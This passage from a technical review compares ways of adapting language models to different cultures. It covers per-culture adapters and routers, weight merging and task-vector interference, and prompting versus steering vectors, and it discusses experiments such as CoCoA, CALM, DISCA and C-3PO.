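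Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *CoCoA*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to complete sentences in ten languages. Some sentences name a culture, such as one about a typical Korean dessert drink, and others give no cue, such as one about drinking alone at home. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates a Western item, such as espresso, above a local one, such as the Korean rice drink sikhye. It should be near 0 when the sentence names the culture and near 50 when there is no cue.

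| | Culture named (target 0) | No cue (target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| One adapter per language | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| One shared adapter | 17.2 | 56.2 |

When the sentence named a culture, the shared adapter achieved 91% of the improvement that separate adapters did. It did worse without a cue, overshooting the neutral target by about 6 points. Tuning explains some of this overshoot, because Lee and colleagues had adjusted the training settings for some of the separate adapters. Without those adjustments, the separate adapters scored 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points could be due to interference.

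This is an easy test, however, because the examples in the ten languages hardly conflict. Korean and Arabic examples both train the model to rate Western items lower when the sentence names another culture. Lee and colleagues found that training worked almost entirely this way. In sentences with a cue, the log-probability of the Western item fell by 6.87 on average, while that of the local item rose by only 0.21. One adapter can learn this for ten languages at once, but it would have more trouble with groups that want opposite answers to the same question, like those at 2 and 9.

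Training models separately also doesn't guarantee that they will be distinct. Agarwal and colleagues turned survey responses into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for 20 countries. They used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They then compared the models with GLOBE, a survey of managers that scores societies on nine dimensions. Training moved each model closer to its own country, reducing its error by 15.7% to 27.7%. But the five models remained close together, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real countries. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred answers alone, kept 30%. Each model was trained on only its own country's data, so interference between cultures cannot explain their similarity. Even if a router always picked the right one of five such models,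 users in India and Japan would still get fairly similar answers.

### CALM: experts for ways of communicating

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) organises experts by dimensions of communication instead of by country or profile. It has three pools of four experts. The contextuality pool covers how much speakers leave unsaid, the interpersonality pool covers politeness and social distance, and the normativity pool covers what people consider proper or offensive. Japanese and Korean users might then share an expert for indirect speech without sharing everything else. Each expert is a small transformer layer that scores all the inputs in a batch and processes those it scores highest.

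With Qwen3-32B as the base, CALM had an F1 score of 89.1 on CultureAtlas, a set of true and false statements about customs. Replacing the experts with one shared network lowered this to 83.5, and merging the three pools into one lowered it to 82.9. So experts helped only when Shen and colleagues divided them by dimension. These tests don't compare dividing experts by dimension with dividing them by country, and they don't show that the politeness experts handle politeness. Part of CALM's training also still uses group labels, based on language, region or community.

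### When the router guesses wrong

CultureManager's router chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. But the main tasks came from five cultures with five different languages, so recognising Turkish was enough to choose the Turkish adapter. Routing would be harder for a Turkish user writing in English, or for a Spanish sentence that could come from Madrid or Mexico City. The router was less accurate on spam, which Zhang and colleagues suggest contains fewer cultural cues. The "Others" option limits the harm when the router detects no cue, because it can leave the original model unchanged.

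Choosing the wrong adapter also does little harm if the adapters are not very distinct. Most of Adilazuarda and colleagues' survey-trained Llama adapters were not the best on their own culture's test, so even a router that always matched the adapter to the culture would often have loaded a weaker one.

Sun and colleagues tested CuMA with missing profiles but not with false ones. When the profile was absent from both the prompt and the router, and routing was switched off, accuracy was 32.2%, about the same as without any training. They note that real profiles may be incomplete, inaccurate, or unavailable for privacy reasons.

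Lee and colleagues' results show that applying a culture to everything a user writes can make a model less neutral when a sentence contains no cultural cue. Giving the model a Korean or Arab background in the prompt, for example, moved the score for these sentences from 43.4 to 40.5, further from neutral. It barely changed the score for sentences that named the culture, which went from 36.4 to 36.2. Their adapters avoided this problem because Lee and colleagues trained them on both kinds of sentence, with the same pairs of items in each. A developer still has to pick the adapter for the language, but the adapter learns not to favour either item when the sentence gives no reason to.

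After producing an answer, CALM checks it by estimating which culture it reflects and comparing that estimate with its internal representation of the culture. If the two differ too much, CALM revises the representation and generates a second answer. Without this check, its score on CultureAtlas fell from 89.1 to 86.7. The check can catch an answer that doesn't match the culture CALM inferred, but if CALM has mistaken an Indonesian user for a Malaysian one, a consistently Malaysian answer will pass.

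## The case for merging cultural models into one

Routers can send a user to the wrong adapter, and they slow the model down. Merging removes the need for a router by combining weights trained on several cultures into one set. The merged model has no adapters to select or load at run time, so it runs as fast as its base model.

Merging also doesn't require anyone to pool the training data. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, point out that privacy rules and licences often make this impossible. Institutes in Ankara and Tokyo could each train a copy of the same base model and publish only the weights, which somebody else could then combine. One coefficient per region would set how much each model contributes, and it could be changed without further training.

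Few studies have directly tested this idea on cultural values. No published experiment appears to have merged models trained on the values of different countries. Most of the evidence comes from models for different languages, images or music.

### Training separately and merging later

In *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026), Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues measured how much time and money merging saves. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, then merged them. Training the adapters in parallel took 2.2 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for one model trained on all the data, but cost almost as much. The larger saving came with the first update, which added more English examples. They retrained only the English adapter and merged again, which took 1.0 hour instead of 3.8 and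 cost $31.50 instead of $119.70.

One of Dmonte and colleagues' merged models matched joint training on commonsense questions (80.0% against 79.5%). On sentiment analysis, it had a lower F1 score (72.4 against 75.0), mainly because its English score was almost 11 points lower. They also report equal quality on summaries, but none of the models, merged or not, had more than about 1% word overlap with the reference summaries. Unless that figure is a reporting error, this is weak evidence.

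Speakers of smaller languages have another reason to merge models. Without merging, they have to repeat the work of adapting a chat model to their language whenever a better one is released. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, tried to avoid this by training base models on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, then merging them with chat models from the same family. They added two task vectors to the shared base model, one for the language and one for chat.

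The merged models could follow instructions in the new languages without instruction data in those languages, and one model could gain several languages at once. The Basque vector also works with later chat models if they come from the same base model.

### Adding a region to a global model

The most direct test of a regional coefficient is *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from Gemma 3 27B, which can answer questions about images, and trained a copy on pictures and text from Southeast Asia. They then averaged the copy with the original:

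W(β) = β W(regional) + (1 − β) W(global)

This is the task-vector formula with a single vector, because it equals W(global) + β [W(regional) − W(global)]. To choose β, they tried four values and looked for the highest

(1 − α) Q(regional) + α Q(global)

where each Q is an average benchmark score. The number α sets how much global performance counts. They took it from the KOF Globalisation Index, using the part that measures contact between people in different countries, which gave 0.43 for Southeast Asia.

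| Share of regional model (β) | Regional score | Global score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original) | 56.3 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| 5% | 63.7 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| 10% | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| 50% | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| 70% | 56.0 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| 100% (unmerged) | 42.2 | 42.1 | 42.2 |

Merging in 10% of the regional model raised the regional score by 7.5 points and the global score by 0.9. This merge scored best on both, so any value of α would have led to the same choice, and the globalisation index made no difference.

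Nearly all the regional gain came from one of the three benchmarks, SEA-VQA, where the score rose from 41.0 to 61.7. The other two rose by 0.1 and 1.7 points. The regional model alone scored 41.9 on SEA-VQA, so the merged model did about 20 points better than either source model. A small amount of regional training may have helped the original model use knowledge it already contained, or simply answer in the expected form.

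Native speakers' rankings were more mixed. They ranked the original, the 10% merge and the unmerged regional model, and a higher score means a better average rank. The merge did better than the original on regional material (2.22 against 2.09) but worse on global material (2.42 against 2.54). Here the choice of α does matter. At 0.43 the merge wins by 2.31 to 2.29, but above about 0.52 the original would win. It is also debatable whether a region's international contacts show how much its people want a model to know about the rest of the world.

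The best coefficient varied with the type of model. For a model that matches images with text, Cahyawijaya and colleagues got the best result with 75% of the regional version, while a merge with 25% did slightly worse than no regional training. The coefficient therefore has to be tuned for each model, and a single value has to serve all 11 countries in the region. Indonesian speakers ranked the language model's 10% merge slightly below the original, while Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Filipino speakers preferred the merge.

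### Merging four musical traditions

The Southeast Asian merge added one region to a global model, so no two regional vectors had to share the same weights. In *CultureMERT*, Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos (2025) merged four cultures at once. They started from MERT, a model that turns music recordings into embeddings and had been trained mostly on Western music. They trained a separate copy further on each tradition, using 200 hours each of Turkish makam, Hindustani and Carnatic music, and 50 hours of Greek folk music. They then added the four task vectors to the base model, scaling each by the same λ. For comparison, they trained a fifth copy on all 650 hours.

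To test the models, they froze each one and trained a small classifier on top to recognise features such as instruments, genres and ragas (the melodic modes of Indian classical music). Averaged over six datasets, two of them Western, the base model scored 66.1, the single-tradition models 66.8 to 68.3, the merged model 69.1 and the jointly trained model 69.3. Merging therefore gave almost all the benefit of joint training. The jointly trained model's small lead came from Hindustani music, where its average precision was 63.5 against the merged model's 59.3. The merged model did slightly better on the Greek and Western datasets.

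Merging even helped where separate training had failed. Training only on Greek music lowered the model's average precision on that music from 56.5 to 53.5, perhaps because 50 hours was too little, while the merged model scored 57.3.

Results again depended on the coefficient λ. The best value was 0.2, a little below the 0.25 that would give a plain average of the four models, and λ = 1 did badly on every dataset. Kanatas and colleagues compared these values on the same datasets they used to report results, so the merged model's score may be slightly too high.

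Music tagging is a favourable case for merging because recognising a Turkish makam doesn't conflict with recognising a Carnatic raga. The classifiers were also trained on the merged model's vectors, so they could adjust to any distortion from the merge. A merged chatbot has to produce its answers directly, and people from different cultures may want different answers to the same question.

### When task vectors oppose each other

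Suppose two weights in a base model are 0.50 and 0.20. Training on Turkish data raises both by 0.04. Training on Japanese data raises the first by 0.04 and lowers the second by 0.04.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Turkish model | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Japanese model | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Averaging keeps the change to the first weight but cancels the change to the second, which returns to its value in the base model. Larger coefficients don't solve this. If we add both vectors at full strength, the first weight overshoots to 0.58 and the second is still 0.20.

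A common remedy is TIES, which stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". It discards the smallest changes, checks whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to a positive or negative total, and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If the Turkish change to a weight is +0.06 and the Japanese change is −0.02, a plain average gives +0.02. TIES drops the Japanese change so that it doesn't weaken the Turkish one, which gives +0.06.

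Researchers often look for interference by measuring the cosine similarity of two task vectors. A value near zero means the vectors are almost at right angles, which is usually taken as a sign that they will merge well. Dmonte and colleagues expected their language vectors to be similar because all the adapters had learned the same task, but the similarity between any two languages was fairly low, even for related ones such as English and German. Low similarity is consistent with their mostly successful merges, but it doesn't rule out conflict. In the example, the Turkish and Japanese vectors disagree on one weight, yet their cosine similarity is exactly zero because they agree on the other.

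### Translation into different languages

Gain and colleagues found much worse interference in translation. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 3B to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs per language. They then merged the four models that translate into English, and separately the four that translate out of it. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

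| | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Four separate models, each on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Best of four merging methods | 22.1 | 3.6 |

When all the models wrote in English, the merged model scored about a third lower than the separate models but still beat joint training. When each model wrote in a different language, merging erased nearly everything they had learned, and the model merged with TIES scored 0.25, far below the base model before training.

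To look for the cause, Gain and colleagues compared the separate models layer by layer. The models used almost the same neurons, so their languages weren't stored in different parts of the network. They differed in how their last layers arranged representations. Gain and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. In the final layer, the models scored above 0.95 against one another while reading English, but only 0.10 to 0.25 while writing. Models that all wrote English scored 0.78 to 0.89. Putting the language-specific upper layers back into a merged model improved its translations, which supports this explanation, although Gain and colleagues call the support preliminary.

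The base model's weakness in Indian languages made the failure worse. In a second test with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, the base model scored 19.4, the best merge 20.9 and joint training 24.8, which matched the average of the separate models. One set of weights could therefore hold all four skills, but merging kept only about a quarter of the improvement. Merged LoRA adapters did worst, scoring below 0.1 in the Indian languages, compared with 18.0 when used separately.

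Dmonte and colleagues' merged adapters worked far better, although their summaries were also in different languages. They used only 3,000 to 5,000 training examples for each language, and Llama could already write all five. Merging probably works best when the base model is already competent and training changes it only slightly.

Research on Faroese also suggests that the problem lies in merging rather than in the languages. In *Family Matters* (2025), which adapts small models to Faroese through related languages, joint training with LoRA fitted Faroese text better than merging did. Further training on Faroese after the merge repaired some of the damage. An engineer could also train a merged cultural model further, but would need training data again.

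### What this implies for conflicting values

The closest experiments on values concern what people want from an assistant rather than what different countries believe. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) blends adapters trained with different priorities to reach a balance that no existing adapter provides. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) merge models trained to be helpful with models trained to be harmless. They argue that much of the interference between the models begins in the training data. If the more helpful of two answers is also the more harmful one, the two models learn opposite preferences, and their weights move in opposing directions.

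Their solution is to remove such examples before training. For each pair of answers, they compute how much better the preferred answer scores on each value, which gives a list of gaps g₁ to gₙ, and then

consistency = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / (√n × √(g₁² + … + gₙ²))

If the preferred answer is one unit better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the consistency is 1. If it is one unit more helpful but half a unit less harmless, the consistency is 0.32. Training uses only pairs whose consistency is above a chosen threshold. Xu and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods achieved.

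Applying this filter to Turkish and Japanese preferences, for instance, would remove many of the examples on which the two groups disagree. The resulting models should merge well, but they would have learned mainly what the two cultures have in common.

Merging without the filter could have a similar result. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the translation results, since nobody seems to have tested it on cultural values. Changes that several cultures share should survive the merge, while opposing changes should partly cancel, moving the merged model back towards the base. This would resemble the mean collapse that Sun and colleagues describe in joint training, but the model would end up near its original default, which is usually Western, and not necessarily midway between the cultures. TIES would instead favour the culture with the larger changes. *Model Merging in the Era of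 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts it as an advantage that TIES preserves the dominant signal in each weight when values conflict, but this is less attractive if that signal comes from the country with the most training data.

The inference could be too pessimistic. Opinions aren't stored in single weights, and a model can respond differently to "I live in Turkey" and "I live in Japan". If the training examples always named the country, the two sets of weight changes might interfere less. But one jointly trained translation model wrote in the right language, so the prompts presumably named the target language, and merging still failed.

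### Negotiating between regional models

Developers can also keep the regional models separate and combine their outputs. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned eight models on WVS answers from Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand, including each answer in proportion to how many people gave it.

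Two models then negotiate over a contentious topic:

1. Each starts with a few guidelines that express its culture's position.
2. The system works out how much weight each side should give to each of its guidelines, looking for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own weights alone.
3. Each model proposes new guidelines in response to the other's position. The system scores them for similarity to the model's original position, similarity to the other side's position, and novelty, in a ratio of 5:5:2.
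4. The best proposal joins the list if it improves the score. The negotiation ends when neither side can find an improvement.

In one case, models representing English-speaking and African-Islamic cultures both ended up giving the most weight to respect for sovereignty. In ordinary debates, by contrast, the models' positions drifted towards the American position.

Across seven pairs of countries, negotiation scored 84% on a measure of mutual acceptance, and debate scored 41%. The measure compares the distance between the two models before and after they negotiate or debate, based on how predictable each model's answers are to the other. The printed formula divides the final distance by the initial one, which would make a high score bad, so the 84% is presumably the share of the distance that negotiation removed. The models also kept 56% of their original value positions with negotiation and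 50% with debate.

Negotiation produces a compromise, which may suit a policy document but doesn't give a Thai user an answer from a Thai perspective. It also handles only two cultures at a time and requires running several models, so it lacks the main practical advantage of merging.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes another way to combine outputs, in which models of different communities each answer and a separate model weighs the answers by community size. This can preserve disagreement that averaging the models' weights might erase. But it works only if each model represents its community well, an assumption the paper calls strong and difficult to test.

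## The case for prompting and per-question correction instead

Prompts work on closed models, which include most of the strongest ones, and don't require a developer to choose a layer or a steering strength. When a better model comes out, the developer can reuse the prompt unchanged but would have to build a new steering vector, because a vector has to come from the model it steers.

People who prefer prompts also object that a steering vector adds the same αv for every question, even though a country's difference from the model's defaults varies by question. Egyptians may be much more religious than those defaults suggest but only slightly different in their views on taxes. A model given "Egypt" and the question together can, in principle, adjust its answer according to how much the country matters to that question.

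### How well naming the country works

Tao and colleagues tested OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to the survey data for 71% to 81% of 107 countries and territories. The average distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map fell by 35% to 39% for these three models, compared with 12% for GPT-3 and 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo. This fits the claim that prompting works better as models improve. But naming the country could also increase the distance. GPT-4o had been closest to Finland, but ended up 2.43 units away when the prompt named it. Jordan had been the furthest away, and naming it brought GPT-4o to within 0.36 units.

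Later models do better. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared the answers of four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) with survey data from 40 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so placing every country at the centre would have been more accurate. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, a reduction of 61% to 71%. Part of the improvement over Tao and colleagues' results may come from the method, because Daryani and colleagues asked each model what share of the population would choose each answer, instead of asking it to answer as one person.

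The prompted answers were also somewhat out of date. The survey wave that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest wave, and adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. A steering vector that imitates the effect of naming a country would probably have the same problem.

### The wording of the prompt

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (July 2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared different ways of naming the country. They tested four models on 101 WVS questions, in 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Egypt. They measured how far each model's plain English answer was from the survey responses, then subtracted the distance after changing the prompt. Positive numbers in the table mean the changed prompt helped.

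| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth from its starting value of 0.343. Gemini's result was slightly better, but Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecast questions.

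These gains look small next to those of Daryani and colleagues, partly because each model had to choose a single answer. If a yes-or-no question divides a country evenly, either answer is 0.5 away from the survey result, so even a perfect forecaster can't reach zero error. The 101 questions also cover subjects on which the models did badly, such as trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, but it greatly overestimated institutional trust in India and missed the unusually high trust in China. It improved by only 0.010 to 0.025 for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen moved away from the survey data for all three. Prompts seem to help most when a country differs from the model's default in well-known ways.

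Veselovsky and colleagues built their steering vectors to imitate "I live in Turkey", and Khanuja and colleagues compared theirs with "I am from Thailand". In the table, a sentence like these had only a tenth as much effect on GPT-5.4 as asking for a forecast. Such sentences work very well for local facts, but they are a weak standard for judging steering on values.

Developers can also tune prompts automatically. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses software that repeatedly rewrites the cultural instruction to bring the model's answers closer to survey data, then tests the result on countries left out of the tuning. A fair comparison would tune the prompt and the steering vector to a similar extent.

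Wedgwood and colleagues' results give little support for training a regional model instead. On the Arabic questions, asking for a forecast improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.114 but moved Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, 0.022 further from the survey. Russian and Hindi models also did worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini on forecasts. But Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so its result is better evidence about small models than about regional training.

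### DISCA: correcting each question with a simulated panel

A prompt doesn't set how far the model's answers shift. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) try to control the size of the shift for each question. Their method is called DISCA, for Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment, but it only adjusts the model's scores for the possible answers and leaves its activations unchanged.

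Their main test is MultiTP, a multilingual set of dilemmas based on the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In each scenario, the model must choose between two groups that differ in one attribute: species, gender, age, fitness, social status or number. Let δ be the model's score for option B minus its score for option A. DISCA then works as follows:

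1. Use average WVS answers to describe four people from the country: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and one who represents the whole population.
2. Put the scenario to the model without a persona and again as each of the four people. Do this with the options in both orders, to cancel any preference for A or B. This gives one δ without a persona and four with one.
3. Average the four persona values, and blend in some of the value without a persona.
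4. Search at random for a small adjustment that moves the score closer to the personas' values. Moving away from a persona counts about twice as much as moving closer, so the search avoids adjustments that one of them strongly opposes. Run the search twice, and keep less of the adjustment if the two results differ.
5. Pull the score towards the running average of earlier scores for the same country.

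If the two searches in step 4 suggest adjustments d₁ and d₂, DISCA multiplies their average by

r = exp(−(d₁ − d₂)² / 0.04)

If the searches give 0.12 and 0.08, r is 0.96, so almost all of the average adjustment of 0.10 remains. If they give 0.30 and −0.10, the average is still 0.10, but r is 0.02, so almost nothing remains.

The idea behind this is that a panel that disagrees is a less reliable guide. Suppose each persona's value equals the country's true value plus independent noise with variance τ². If the correct move away from the model's default is Δ, the best fraction of the panel's suggested move to make is

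Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/4)

With Δ = 1, this is 80% when the variance is 1 and 50% when it is 4. Δ is unknown, so DISCA can't use the formula directly and relies on whether the two searches agree.

DISCA moved all seven tested models closer to human preferences across 20 countries, by 10% to 24% for six models and 3% for the smallest. Dao-Sy and colleagues compared it with other methods on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The table shows each method's average distance from human preferences.

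| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.454 |
| One prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| The same correction to every scenario for a country | 0.439 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Average over six prompted personas | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

Steering did about as well as adding a fixed correction to every scenario, which fits the objection that a vector shifts every answer the same way. But the ordinary prompt did even worse than steering. These results are better evidence for asking the model to answer as several people than for describing the country.

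### Where DISCA's improvement comes from

Dao-Sy and colleagues also switched off parts of DISCA and found that disagreement among the personas hardly matters. In the two models with complete records, the adjustment left after step 4 was typically 1% or less of the personas' average score. Removing this adjustment slightly improved results for all seven models. Most of the gain comes from averaging the personas and the running average in step 5.

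The running average doesn't fit well with correcting each question separately. It takes effect after 50 scenarios, and by about the 120th it counts for more than the current scenario. By the last of the 310 scenarios, it supplies about 93% of the score. It also combines all six attributes, so earlier choices between people and animals affect a later choice between young and old. On Phi-4, averaging the personas reduced the distance from 0.454 to 0.378, and adding the running average reduced it to 0.344. In four of the other models, most or all of the improvement came from the running average.

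Some of the improvement may have little to do with culture. Dividing the original model's δ by 8, which only makes the model less confident, beat DISCA on four of the seven models, although choosing that divisor required looking at the human answers. On two Qwen models, giving DISCA a different country's personas made the average result only slightly worse, and the right personas did better in just 10 to 12 of the 20 countries.

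DISCA also needs the model's score for each answer, which text-only services don't always provide, so it loses some of prompting's main advantage. On two other benchmarks, naming the country in the prompt worked better than DISCA. One of them, CDEval, compares differences between countries with Hofstede's cultural scores. The correlation was 0.27 when the prompt named the country and 0.13 with DISCA.

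### Was the comparison with steering fair?

Dao-Sy and colleagues built a steering vector for each country from contrasting prompts. Some prompts asked Phi-4 to answer as someone from the country who holds a particular value, and others asked it to answer as someone with the opposite values. The researchers added the vector at layer 32 with a strength of 1.5 and do not describe searching for a better layer or strength. They acknowledge that steering at several layers or improving the prompts might have helped.

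This is a weak test of steering. Veselovsky and colleagues' vectors worked only in some layers, and the layer the DFKI team picked in advance was not the best one. DISCA had more preparation, since its settings came from trials on five of the 20 countries in the final test. Unlike the steered model, it also carried information from one scenario to the next.

Still, the persona average alone scored 0.378, well ahead of steering's 0.430 (lower is better), so DISCA's running average doesn't explain the whole difference. A better vector that closed that gap would have a practical advantage, because DISCA evaluates ten prompts for every scenario and took about 3.6 times as long as an ordinary answer. Dao-Sy and colleagues have shown that one barely tuned vector does poorly on moral dilemmas, but not that steering in general does.

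### C-3PO: the same answer in every language

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, also use steering as a baseline, but with a different aim. Suppose the prompt says that the user is British. Asked about literature, a model may name Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. Resck and colleagues want it to give the same answer in both languages, since the user is the same person. Their method, C-3PO, trains a LoRA adapter in four steps:

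1. Take multiple-choice questions about everyday life from BLEnD, remove the names of countries, and ask the model each question in eight languages.
2. Take the answer that the most languages gave as the target. Skip the question if there is a tie or if no two languages agree.
3. For each language, pair the target with a rejected answer. If the model gave a different valid answer in that language, use that. Otherwise, pick another option at random.
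4. Train the model to prefer the target, using direct preference optimization and keeping all eight versions of a question in the same batch.

They measure consistency with a version of Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If pairs of languages agree 55% of the time and would agree 25% of the time by chance, κ is 0.40. Invalid answers count as disagreements. The steering and persona-prompt rows are averages over eight nationalities.

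| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.581 |
| Persona steering | 0.309 | 0.412 | 0.581 |
| Persona prompt | 0.324 | 0.424 | 0.618 |
| C-3PO, no persona | 0.405 | 0.484 | 0.658 |

The steering vectors, derived from the difference between prompts with and without a persona, had almost no effect on consistency. They also did little to make the models choose the right country's answer. The models chose it 42% to 58% of the time with a persona prompt, but 29% to 32% of the time with the vector, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

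Resck and colleagues gave steering a better chance than Dao-Sy and colleagues did by trying several groups of layers and six strengths on separate validation questions. However, their highest strength was 1, while Veselovsky and colleagues usually got the best results with a strength of 2 at a single layer. If Resck and colleagues chose their settings for consistency, their vectors may also have been too weak to bring out a country's answers.

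C-3PO's aim conflicts with making answers depend on the prompt's language. Suppose a model is asked the color of pumpkins in eight languages and answers "orange" in six and "green" in two. C-3PO would train it to say "orange" in all eight, whereas Veselovsky and colleagues might want to keep the two "green" answers and look for other languages in which "green" would be right.

Resck and colleagues say that adapting to the language is often appropriate when the user's background is unknown, and they recommend consistency training only when a persona makes the expected culture clear. But C-3PO's training questions don't name a country, so the adapter learns to ignore the language when it may be the only clue to the user's culture. A developer could avoid this by loading the adapter only when the user's country is known.

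Consistency training can also weaken local knowledge, as Han and colleagues found with other methods. C-3PO lowered Llama's accuracy on the original BLEnD questions from 69.8% to 62.0% for the countries in its training data, and from 62.2% to 56.7% for other countries. The other two models lost much less or nothing. A version of C-3PO that accounts for the model's confidence in each language recovered most of Llama's loss.

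### The reply from supporters of steering

The tests on Phi-4 and in the C-3PO paper used steering instead of a cultural prompt, but a developer can use both. Khanuja and colleagues' steered texts usually beat unsteered ones even when both prompts named the country. A vector could be worth adding to a good prompt even if it replaces one poorly. However, they tested creative writing with a very simple prompt, so it is unclear whether a vector would add anything to a forecasting prompt on survey questions.

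## Do models contain internal cultural directions?

A steering vector for Turkey can only work if something inside the model corresponds to Turkey. The idea that models contain such cultural directions can mean three things, and each needs a different experiment:

- Someone who sees only the activations can tell which country the text is about.
- Removing some part of the model makes its cultural answers worse while leaving the rest of its abilities mostly intact.
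- Adding or strengthening some part makes the model give a particular culture's answers.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and steering needs the last one, about adding. Activations carry much information that the model never uses, so being able to read the country from them doesn't show that it affects the answer. Removing a component shows that the model relies on it, but not that the component can be used to control the answer. For example, a model that loses the neurons storing Turkish recipes will answer questions about Turkish food badly, but turning those neurons up won't necessarily make it answer as someone from Turkey would.

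### Reading a country from the activations

The widest evidence on reading comes from *The Culture Within*, which covers 75 countries and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The researchers gave each model the same scenarios with and without the country's name. Each time, they recorded the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and measured how far the name had moved it:

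shift = length of [h(country named) − h(no country)] / length of h(no country)

Naming the United States moved all three models less than naming any other country. The shift was about half the average for non-Anglophone countries in Llama and Gemma, and 73% of that average in Qwen. A model that hasn't been told the country is therefore already close to where naming the United States would move it. Canada and the United Kingdom were also among the four smallest shifts in every model, but New Zealand's was only the 31st smallest in Gemma, so the default seems more American than generally English-speaking.

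The further a country's name moved the model's activations, the more it improved the model's answers for that country, with correlations of .56 for Llama, .49 for Gemma and .65 for Qwen. Leaving out the five Anglophone countries lowered the correlations only to between .40 and .59. This doesn't prove that a larger shift causes better answers. If a country rarely appears in the training text, its name might move the activations more because it is unusual, and the model's default answers for that country might also be poor, which leaves more room for improvement.

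The researchers also used the activations to compare countries. They averaged the vectors for each country, subtracted the average over all countries, and measured the angle between each pair. The angles were similar across the three models, with correlations of .70 to .86 between them. For the 43 countries that the WVS covers, the researchers then tested whether countries with closer vectors also give more similar survey answers. The correlation was .34 for Llama, .28 for Gemma and .52 for Qwen. Because neighbouring countries tend to have similar values, they also controlled for geographic distance and world region, which reduced the correlations to .25, .23 and .44.

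So the activations contain some information about which countries have similar values, not just which are near each other. But the relationship is loose. Even with Qwen's correlation of .52, the ranking of one set of distances accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

The text of the scenarios may also account for part of it. Each country's scenarios are written from its own documented norms. If two countries' scenarios both concern respect for elders, the countries' average vectors will be similar even if their names contribute nothing. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers compare countries by the shift that the name causes, which removes most of this problem, but they use the full averages for the comparison with the survey.

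Khanuja and colleagues selected sparse features that vary with the country, so these features are also evidence that country information can be read from a model's activations. None of this evidence shows that a model uses the information when it answers.

### Recognising a god and naming one

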